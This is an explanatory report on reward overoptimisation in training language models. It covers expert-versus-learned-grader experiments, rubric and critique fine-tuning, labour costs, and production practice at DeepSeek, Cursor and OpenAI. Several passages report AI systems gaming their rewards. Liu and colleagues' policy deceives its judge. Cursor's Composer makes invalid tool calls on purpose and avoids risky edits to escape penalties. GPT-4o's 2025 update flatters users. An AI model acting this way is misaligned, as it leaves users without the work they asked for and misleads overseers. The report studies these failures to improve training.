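An ensemble of reward models needs more computing than a single model but no more expert time. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reduced the computing by giving one reward model three output layers, which did about as well as three separate models. But an ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share, and members trained on the same expert's labels will share that expert's mistakes.

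The evidence that limiting KL divergence helps is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The gold score levelled off sooner with the penalty, but was no higher at any given divergence. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policy exploited the judge every time. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives a theoretical reason why a penalty can fail. If very large errors in the reward model are rare enough, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily good. If they are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

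Early stopping preserves the policy's gains if the developer knows when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak grader, training past step 200 destroyed a quarter of the HealthBench gain. The training reward couldn't be used to detect this loss because it rose until the end. The researchers found a signal in the policy itself by measuring how much less probable the policy makes its rubric-guided answers when it can't see the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric, and in all four main runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three checkers' score.

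*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family, which grades the policy's outputs every 20 steps alongside the training judge. If a judge is too generous or too strict by a constant amount, all its scores shift equally, so this bias can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. That reasoning fails if the stronger judge can also be manipulated, as gpt-oss-120b could.

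Experts could give a more trustworthy warning that the policy is getting worse, at a manageable price. Having them compare 100 pairs of outputs from the current policy and an earlier version, at $202 per pair, would cost about $20,000 and give a result with a statistical error of about five percentage points. Ten such checks would cost about $200,000, a small fraction of the $102 million needed to reward a million outputs at an hour each. Experts would miss a slight decline, but they would easily notice a policy that had stopped doing its task, as Liu and colleagues did when they discovered the deception by reading outputs.

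Better grading also helps. Replacing the weak grader with the strong one reduced the loss in overall quality, as judged without a rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science. Rubric Dropout varies the rubric during training by leaving out a random part of the criteria at each step, but it can't add a criterion that the expert left out. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs a rubric's defects before training starts. Developers can also update the proxy with new judgments during training.

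### Whether human reward would avoid the problem

Rewarding the policy with the expert's own verdicts would prevent some of the overoptimization that comes from errors in a reward model. A person who had asked for an essay would notice immediately if the policy refused to write it. People can also change their standards when they see a new trick, whereas a reward model stays the same until someone retrains it.

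A human verdict is also a proxy for what the person wants. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it was not. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that policies trained on human approval can learn to win approval without being right.

The errors a policy can exploit also depend on how long people spend on each output. If they spent only about a minute, the policy would learn what passes a quick reading. Experts who spent an hour on each would make fewer exploitable mistakes, but 10,000 of their scores would last only about 20 steps of a run like R1-Zero's. None of the planted biases had shown its effect by then, so such a run would probably avoid overoptimization mainly because it ended before the policy had learned much.

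## An experiment that compares direct expert reward with cheaper substitutes

To measure how much quality is lost when a learned grader replaces the expert, a developer needs a comparison run in which the expert rewards every output. Human experts would make that run very expensive, so Ye and Benton used a strong language model as the expert. It graded every output of one policy, which served as the standard for comparison. A weaker grader rewarded other policies, and the expert graded only a small share of their outputs to train and check that grader.

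### Two tasks and a stand-in expert

In the story setting, Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words on topics of one to five words, with 500 topics for training and 150 for evaluation. Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert. It was instructed to write a detailed critique of each story and then score it from 0 to 100. Stories had to be coherent and technically sound, and they lost points for clichés and explicit philosophical musings.

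In the research setting, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for an AI alignment project (research on making AI systems act as people intend) and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment that one researcher could finish in about a week. Ye and Benton had about 360 real proposals from two training programmes for alignment researchers, and kept 60 for testing. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a report on each plan and scored the plan on a scale where 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher and 100 that of a world-class one.

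The weak grader in each setting was built on the same model as the policy, so it was much less capable than the expert.

### The ceiling and the floor

For the ceiling, Ye and Benton trained the policy directly on the expert's scores for on the order of 100,000 outputs. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. With further training, the policy's outputs lost their variety, and the researchers chose by hand where to cut the run off. They then measured every cheaper method against this gain:

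performance gap recovered = (method's final score − starting score) / (ceiling score − starting score)

A method that raises the story score by 14 points, for example, recovers about 35% of the gap.

For the floor, the researchers trained against the weak grader, using the grading instructions they had written for the expert. The policy overoptimized within a few hundred steps. The expert scored the policy every 50 to 100 steps, and the researchers kept the last version before the expert's score fell. This recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). Haiku 4.5 was evidently far more useful for grading plans than Qwen3-8B was for grading stories. The floor still required expert labour, because without the expert's scores a developer wouldn't have known when to stop.

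Using the expert's feedback only to improve the policy's prompt, with no training, recovered nothing for stories and 25% for plans.

### Updating the grader during the run

Ye and Benton's main idea was to return to the expert whenever the weak grader stopped being reliable:

1. The expert grades a fresh sample of the policy's outputs and explains each grade in writing.
2. The researchers use this feedback to improve the weak grader.
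3. The policy trains against the weak grader for 50 steps.
4. The expert grades 100 new outputs. If the average score has dropped by a standard deviation or more, the process returns to step 1. Otherwise, it returns to step 3.

They checked this often because they found overoptimization hard to reverse once it had happened.

In step 2, they chose among many candidate versions of the weak grader by the correlation between each version's advantages and the expert's, calculated for each prompt and averaged over prompts. Suppose an expert gives four plans 9, 6, 5 and 4, and a weak grader gives them 7, 7, 5 and 5. The expert's advantages, or distances from the average, are +3, 0, −1 and −2, and the weak grader's are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The correlation is 6 / (√14 × √4) = 0.80.

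A positive correlation ought to mean that training helps. Since a small training step pushes each output by roughly its probability times its advantage, here the weak grader's, the expert's average score should change in proportion to

average of (expert's score × weak grader's advantage)

which is positive whenever the two graders' advantages are positively correlated. In practice, this estimate was too optimistic and usually predicted a rise even while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suspect that sudden failures, such as incoherent or very long outputs, lower the score faster than gradual improvements raise it. The correlation also fell as training went on.

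To measure the correlation precisely, the researchers used 800 expert-graded stories or 960 expert-graded plans, reusing earlier grades where they could. They needed this many because the candidates' correlations differed by only about ±0.1. If each graded output counted as an independent observation, the statistical error would be up to 0.14 with 50 outputs, which would hide those differences, and about 0.035 with 800.

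### Rubrics and examples in the grader's prompt

Better instructions can improve the weak grader. The model that played the expert read 10 outputs with both graders' comments and wrote a rubric meant to bring the weak grader's judgment closer to the expert's. For stories, Ye and Benton generated 20 such rubrics, kept the three with the highest correlation, and averaged several gradings of each output.

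With rubrics, the story policy recovered up to 35% of the gap using about 3,000 expert grades, compared with roughly 150,000 for direct reward. Almost all of the gain came before the second rubric update. In later rounds the weak grader gave nearly every story a score close to the maximum, and new rubrics didn't fix this. For research plans, rubrics recovered about 35% with a thirtieth as many expert grades as direct reward, slightly less than the 39% that Haiku achieved with the original instructions.

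Putting complete examples of the expert's grading in the weak grader's prompt worked less well than using rubrics. With the examples, the weak grader could match the expert closely at first, but the policy overoptimized sooner than it did with rubrics. Giving the weak grader separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35% with around 5,000 grades, but this approach didn't help with plans.

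The researchers also tried to choose the most informative outputs for the expert to explain, such as those on which the two graders disagreed most, but random choice worked just as well. Choosing questions by disagreement helped Asghari and colleagues a great deal, but their reward model could learn from every answer, whereas a prompt can hold only 5 or 10 graded examples.

### Fine-tuning on the expert's written feedback

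Fine-tuning the weak grader worked much better. Ye and Benton trained it to reproduce the expert's whole grading, including the critique, the reasoning about the score and the score. At fixed intervals, they collected new gradings of the current policy's outputs and trained the grader further.

The grader needed thousands of examples before this helped. With few examples, training lowered its correlation with the expert, and only a larger set raised it above the starting level. The researchers tried three budgets for stories:

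- 20,000 gradings before the run and 10,000 more every 800 steps, which recovered the full gap
- 9,000 gradings before the run and 4,500 more every 500 steps, which recovered about 80%
- 3,000 gradings before the run and 1,500 more every 500 steps, which also recovered about 80%

The two smaller budgets fell short mostly because training became unstable in later rounds. Ye and Benton used the same training settings for every method and think better settings might have prevented the instability. For research plans, the full gap closed even with 3,000 gradings before the run and 1,500 more every 250 steps, about a tenth of the number used for direct reward.

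Fresh feedback improved the grader itself as well as correcting the policy during training. The researchers used the grader from each round to train a new policy from scratch. The graders from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the first-round grader, which had seen only the untrained model's outputs, did not. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs like the starting model's, and the later ones stayed accurate for longer as the policy changed. A developer could therefore reuse a late-round grader in further runs on the same task, with new expert labour needed only for checks.

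### Why written reasons carry more than a score

Ye and Benton also trained a grader on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the largest fine-tuning budget. The policy overoptimized against this grader within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the agreement between the grader's and the expert's scores on the current outputs, but it soon collapsed again.

They also tested the critiques without the scores. They showed the weak grader an expert's critique of a story, had it write its own grading, discarded any grading that mentioned the critique, and trained it on the rest. With the smallest budget, this recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as training on the critiques and scores together. An expert who only writes critiques may therefore teach a grader as much as one who also assigns scores.

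A score contains very little information. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story several times, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If we assume for illustration that the true quality of the stories has a standard deviation of 10 points, one score conveys about ½ log₂(1 + 10² / 4.5²) = 1.3 bits, slightly more than a choice between two stories. A critique of several hundred words can convey far more.

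A critique also shows the grader which feature of the story mattered. Suppose a story gets 45 because its ending is a cliché, and the story is also short. A grader given only the score may learn to penalize short stories. This is much less likely if the critique points out the ending.

However, the scores-only grader's weakness may not come only from its data. It used an extra output layer to produce a number immediately, while the other graders wrote out their reasoning first, and skipping that reasoning may have hurt it. It also failed within 200 steps, and even the largest budget provides new feedback only every 800 steps. Asghari and colleagues updated their reward model after every 64 choices, and a scores-only grader might last longer with updates that frequent.

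Two studies with comments written by people separate the value of reasons more cleanly, because they compare graders of the same design. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, worked with graders that write a critique of two responses and then name the better one. On a public set of comparisons with human comments, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where it picked the right response, and a specialized 7-billion-parameter grader's in 44%. With only two possible verdicts, a grader is often right for the wrong reasons, and training on verdicts alone rewards it anyway. (A model decided whether a critique was flawed by comparing it with the human's. On 49 hand-labelled cases, it was right 45 times.)

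Wang and colleagues then gave the grader an extra reward when its critique made the same main points as the human's. Average accuracy on their seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4% (they print 64.8%, which doesn't match their seven individual scores). They also trained a policy with each grader for 100 steps. Four model judges preferred the policy from the grader with human comments 52% of the time and the other policy 39% of the time, with the rest tied.

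Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, repeated this method with other models and found almost no benefit over training on verdicts. Accuracy was 66.3% against 65.9% with one model and 67.2% against 67.4% with another. It rose to 69.2% and 70.3% when they instead used the same comments to train a second model to list the points that a good critique should cover, then rewarded the grader for covering them correctly. They also kept 60,000 comparisons fixed and varied how many came with human comments, from none to 12,000. The graders improved with each increase. Human reasons therefore add something to verdicts, but reducing each comment to a single number can lose most of that benefit.

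### The price in expert hours

The figures below convert Ye and Benton's results for the story setting into labour, assuming each grade takes an hour of a person's time at $100 an hour. The totals for fine-tuning also assume three updates during the run, which fits the savings Ye and Benton report.

| Source of the reward | Expert grades | Person-years | Cost | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
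| Expert scores every output | 150,000 | 75 | $15 million | 39 points |
| Fine-tuned grader, largest budget | 50,000 | 25 | $5 million | 39 points |
| Fine-tuned grader, smallest budget | 7,500 | 3.8 | $750,000 | about 31 points |
| Rubrics in the prompt | 3,000 | 1.5 | $300,000 | about 14 points |

The rubric version takes the fewest hours in total. It takes about 220 hours per point, only slightly fewer than the 240 for the smallest fine-tuning budget, which produces more than twice the improvement. Direct reward takes more than 3,800 hours per point.

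An hour is too long to grade a 1,000-word story, though it is more plausible for a research plan. A shorter time would reduce every row by the same proportion if all grades took equally long, but written feedback takes longer than a score. Suppose an expert needs five minutes to read and score a story, or fifteen minutes in total if they also write a useful critique. Direct reward would then take 12,500 hours. The largest fine-tuning budget would take just as long, so it would save no time. The smallest would take 1,875 hours, so its twentyfold saving in grades would be less than a sevenfold saving in time.

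The wait for grades would be manageable. If 100 experts each took an hour per plan, the smaller budget for research plans would take them 30 hours before the run and 15 hours at each update. Under direct reward, they would have to grade 128 plans after every step.

### How far the results might carry over to people

A language model is easier to imitate than a human expert. Opus writes long critiques in a consistent style and applies the same written standard every time. Anthropic also made both Opus and the weak grader, and a model probably learns a related model's judgments more easily than a person's. Ye and Benton acknowledge that their stand-in simplifies real expert preferences. The savings with human experts could be considerably smaller, particularly if several experts with different tastes did the grading.

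It's also unclear whether people would agree with the scores in the story setting. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares human and model ratings of stories written by people. The ratings of how surprising a story was were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order), and agreement was weak even on the qualities where the ratings did correlate. A survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), reports that models rank story-writing systems much as people do but judge individual stories less reliably, and GRPO depends on reliable judgments of individual stories. People are an uncertain standard too, since experts in one study that the survey covers agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.41).

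A related weakness of the ceiling is that Opus 4.1 both supplied the rewards and measured the result, so the 39 points include anything the policy learned that Opus 4.1 scores highly but a human reader would not. Gao and colleagues' gold reward had the same limitation. If part of the ceiling comes from such exploitation, then when a method recovers 80% of the gap, the share of the real improvement it recovers may be higher or lower than 80%.

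Ye and Benton tested two tasks, with one or two runs per method. Runs that differed only in random seed varied noticeably, although less than the methods differed from one another. The gap between 35% and 39% for research plans is therefore too small to confidently rank rubrics below the original instructions, but the gap between 35% and 100% is probably real. Each task also has one kind of output, judged by one standard. A grader for legal, medical and engineering work would have to learn many standards and might need separate feedback for each.

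Ye and Benton say that in the rubric versions, most of the expert's grades went into choosing between graders and checking for overoptimization. The story policy wrote 64 outputs per step, and the expert graded 100 outputs every 50 steps, or one in 32, for these checks alone. At that rate, a run as long as the direct-reward run would need about 4,700 grades for checks, more than the whole rubric run used. Fine-tuned graders were robust enough to update on a fixed schedule without these checks, but a developer who didn't already know that would want to keep checking.

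### Studies with human experts

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this comparison with people in the expert's role. Several studies cover parts of it.

The study closest in subject is *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 30-billion-parameter model at Meta to write research plans. A language model extracted research goals and rubrics from published papers, and a frozen copy of the untrained policy graded each plan against its rubric. Human experts spent 225 hours evaluating machine learning plans. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the rubric items. Goel and colleagues kept experts out of the training because of cost and speed, so the study has no expert-rewarded model to serve as a ceiling. It shows that people can notice an improvement produced by a weak grader with good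 rubrics, which is encouraging for the 39% that Haiku reached as its own grader.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports on training with rubrics that experts wrote, with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt. About 1,000 examples raised a model's score on a separate instruction-following benchmark by 8.4 percentage points. The experts wrote their criteria before training, so their labour didn't grow with the number of outputs. In Ye and Benton's work, a model derived the rubrics from graded outputs. The 2026 paper doesn't compare its method with direct expert reward either.

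Earlier work also used a small number of comments from people. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* describes tuning a 40-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 records of written feedback. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* describes a method that needs little human feedback. The model revises its outputs in response to comments and then learns from the revisions. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi used a language model to turn participants' comments into training labels for a reward model, which they report accurately approximated the true reward.

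Measuring the performance gap using human judges would require both the cheaper run and the ceiling run, in which people reward every output directly. The ceiling run is the more expensive one, because its 150,000 rewards would take 75 person-years at an hour per output. On a task that people can judge in a minute, such as a short summary, the same number of rewards would take 2,500 hours and cost about $250,000. However, the savings measured on a quick task might not match those on a slow one.

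## Observations of production training: what rewards the open-ended part

Ye and Benton's comparison covered two tasks and used a model as the expert. Companies that train models for public release have to reward many more kinds of open-ended work, and their technical reports and posts describe how they do it. None of the companies described here reports paying experts to grade every output. Most use learned graders, and some collect rewards from their products' users.

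### Karpathy's doubts in 2024

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, doubted in August 2024 that learned graders could support serious reinforcement learning. In remarks that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check", a proxy for what looks good to human raters, and said developers can't train against it for long before the policy learns to game it. He thought nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated production-grade reinforcement learning of a language model in an open domain. He attributed this to the difficulty of finding an equivalent of winning a game in tasks such as summarizing an article, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python.

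OpenAI announced o1 a month later, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so there is no longer any doubt that large-scale reinforcement learning of language models works where a program can check the answer. Karpathy's example of rewriting Java code in Python is now at least partly in that category, because a developer can run the same tests on both versions, but summaries and jokes still have no such check.

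### DeepSeek-R1's reward models

DeepSeek did not use reward models for maths, code and logic because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and retraining the reward models would have taken a lot of computing and complicated the run. For open-ended work, R1 trained on 66,000 general questions, including creative writing, editing and role-playing, and 12,000 questions about harmlessness. Two reward models scored the answers.

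DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses, and DeepSeek-V3, its earlier chat model, chose the better response in each pair. V3 judged every pair four times, with the two responses in random order to cancel out any bias towards the first one. It was told to write its own answer before comparing the two, then pick one of five verdicts, from significantly better to significantly worse. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts and dropped any pair whose scores differed by a point or less. It kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long answers. The harmlessness model was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe.

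At two minutes per pair, people could have judged the 66,000 pairs in 2,200 hours, for about $220,000 at $100 an hour. That is more than the $82,000 of computing in R1's later training, but a large company could afford it. Many people could have judged these general requests quickly, so DeepSeek's use of a model shows only that model labels were cheaper and more convenient, not that human labels were infeasible.

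DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 steps of R1's final training stage because it found that more steps might lead the policy to exploit them. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* shows this happening, with the helpfulness reward rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. DeepSeek could see the damage because a program can check code. If the policy's essays had become worse in a way that the reward model scored highly, no comparable measurement would have revealed it.

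The final stage raised R1's score from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, two tests of general requests. A version of GPT-4 judges both, and Liu and colleagues later trained a policy that could deceive a judge of this kind. But R1 also did well with human judges. A week after its release, it tied for first with o1 and a Gemini model in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. The reward models may not account for all of the gain, since the same stage included 1,300 steps without them.

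Most of the human labour went into examples for the policy to imitate. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek says it relied on supervised data from human annotators and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. It calls scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge. Karpathy had said something similar about reward models.

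### Generative reward models in 2026

Three technical reports describe newer ways to reward open-ended work: *GLM-5* (2026), from Z.ai, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from StepFun, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). All three developers use programs to score tasks that a program can check. For other tasks, they use a *generative reward model*, which writes out an assessment before reaching a verdict, whereas R1's reward models output a number directly.

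| Model | Open-ended tasks | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5* | writing, translation, role-playing, questions without a fixed answer | rules, reward models that output a number, and generative reward models, in combination |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | general requests | a generative reward model trained on preference pairs, with a penalty for long answers |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | research reports | a model judge that marks each point of a rubric as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied |
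| *DeepSeek-V4* | hard-to-verify tasks | the policy itself, grading with rubrics |

Z.ai also showed its policy answers written by people, to make its style more natural.

DeepSeek changed its approach most, dropping the kind of reward model it used for R1. The network that writes the answers now also grades them, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. DeepSeek says this makes scoring highly robust and gives better performance with only a minimal set of human annotations, but it gives no figures alongside the claim.

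A judge that improves with the policy is less likely to fall behind it than a fixed reward model is, but it may share the policy's blind spots. Qwen3-32B, for instance, marked its own medical answers far more generously than GPT-4.1 did. Training the judge may correct this, but outsiders cannot tell from DeepSeek's published account whether it did.

Generative reward models can still be overoptimized. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* describes a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a judge of the same size, which had been trained to grade and reasoned before each verdict. A separate gold judge rated the policy on the Elo scale used in chess. The policy's rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against an off-the-shelf version of the judge scored 542 at that step, though the judge trained to grade had produced the better policy earlier in the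 run. When the judges answered without reasoning, the trained one kept its advantage throughout. These models are much smaller than DeepSeek-V4, but the result suggests that Karpathy's warning about long runs still applies to the newer graders.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because technical reports often document the use of rubric-like criteria only partially, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). The survey also lists Kimi K2 and Qwen3 among the models whose developers appear to use such criteria.

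### Where the expert hours go

With a rubric, experts do their work before the training run. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), a paper on training a model to write applications, describes the usual process. People write their knowledge of the field into rubrics with help from a language model, and a model then judges how well each output meets them. In the paper's own system, the judge also identifies which part of the output caused a failure, so training can concentrate on that part.

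A rubric, like a reference answer, can be used to grade every output for its prompt. A small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) shows how much expert time this can save. Experts had curated an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria per prompt for 402 prompts, about 3,000 in all. The experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on four-fifths of the prompts, with five passes and eight outputs per prompt, so each rubric applied to 40 outputs. If an expert needed an hour to write a rubric and an hour to grade an output, the rubrics would take about 320 hours and direct grading about 12,800. Even if each rubric took a full working day, using rubrics would save four-fifths of the time, and the next run could reuse them.

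A Gemini model graded all the outputs for about $12, less than a tenth of a cent each. But the policy's average rubric score on held-out prompts rose only from 0.756 to 0.795, and the researchers used those same prompts to pick the best of ten versions. The average training score rose until the third pass and then declined.

Model grading can still slow a larger run, as it did in Ye and colleagues' medical training. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which presents a system for training agents, also calls it a primary bottleneck as rubric-based training scales up.

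Experts also write tasks and model answers. Professionals wrote the 1,320 tasks in GDPval and estimated that each would take 404 minutes on average, so doing them all once would take about 8,900 hours. If experts spent those hours grading instead, at one hour per output, they could grade only 17 steps of a run like R1-Zero's. Producing training tasks of the same kind would take similar labour, but a developer could reuse the tasks in every run. Developers rarely publish how they divide expert time among tasks, answers, rubrics and grades.

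### Rewards from users of a code editor

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, gets human rewards from its users' ordinary work. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and sometimes shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains on these choices.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

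0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy therefore gains from making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions.

The update has the same form as COACH's, with the user's choice in place of the trainer's button press. It needs suggestions from the current policy, so Cursor releases new versions to its users throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours, roughly six times the number of outputs in R1-Zero's whole run. Jain doesn't say how many of these requests Cursor trains on.

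The company reported that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer that they didn't want. For example, if they had been accepting 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and the number they rejected would fall from 70 to about 49.

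Each judgment takes a moment, and Cursor pays nothing for it because users would make it anyway. Many of these users are professional programmers, so the person judging may well have expertise. But pressing Tab records only that a suggestion looked right at a glance, not whether the code later failed or contained a security hole. This is a good reward for a model that predicts the user's next action, but it would be a poor one for a model that writes legal memos.

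### Rewards for a coding agent

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the policy and tests the new version for regressions before release.

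Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Whether an edit survives is a better signal than a keypress because the user has had time to find mistakes, but a bad edit can survive if nobody looks at it closely. The gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy enough to require large batches.

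The policy also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding sessions with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task. Cursor then began counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor's monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits, so Cursor changed the reward.

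Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the judges are real users, who have work to finish and complain when it isn't done. This is plausible for the two tricks they describe, which left users without the work they had asked for. It is less convincing for code that runs and looks right but contains a subtle error, because the user may never notice it.

They also expect agents to work for hours and return to the user only occasionally. Users would then give feedback less often, but on a complete piece of work. A user who checked that work carefully would be doing much the same job as an expert grader, and the developer would again have few judgments to train on.

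### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used feedback from a much broader public. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains with several weighted rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Its early assessment was that the update's changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

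A small change in weights can reverse what a policy learns. Suppose the main reward puts a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and the user ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the frank answer leads by

(1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w

The frank answer scores 0.4 higher than the flattering one when w is 0.2, but 0.2 lower when w is 0.4. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore makes training push the policy towards flattery, even though neither grader's scores have changed.

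The ratings may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI also says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users usually rate an answer before they can know how good it was. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to quit their job can rate its encouragement immediately, but will learn only months later whether quitting was a mistake.

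Experts noticed a problem before the release. Some of the experienced model designers who talk to each new OpenAI model reported that this one felt slightly off. The automated tests looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since promised to block a release over such concerns even when the measurements look good.
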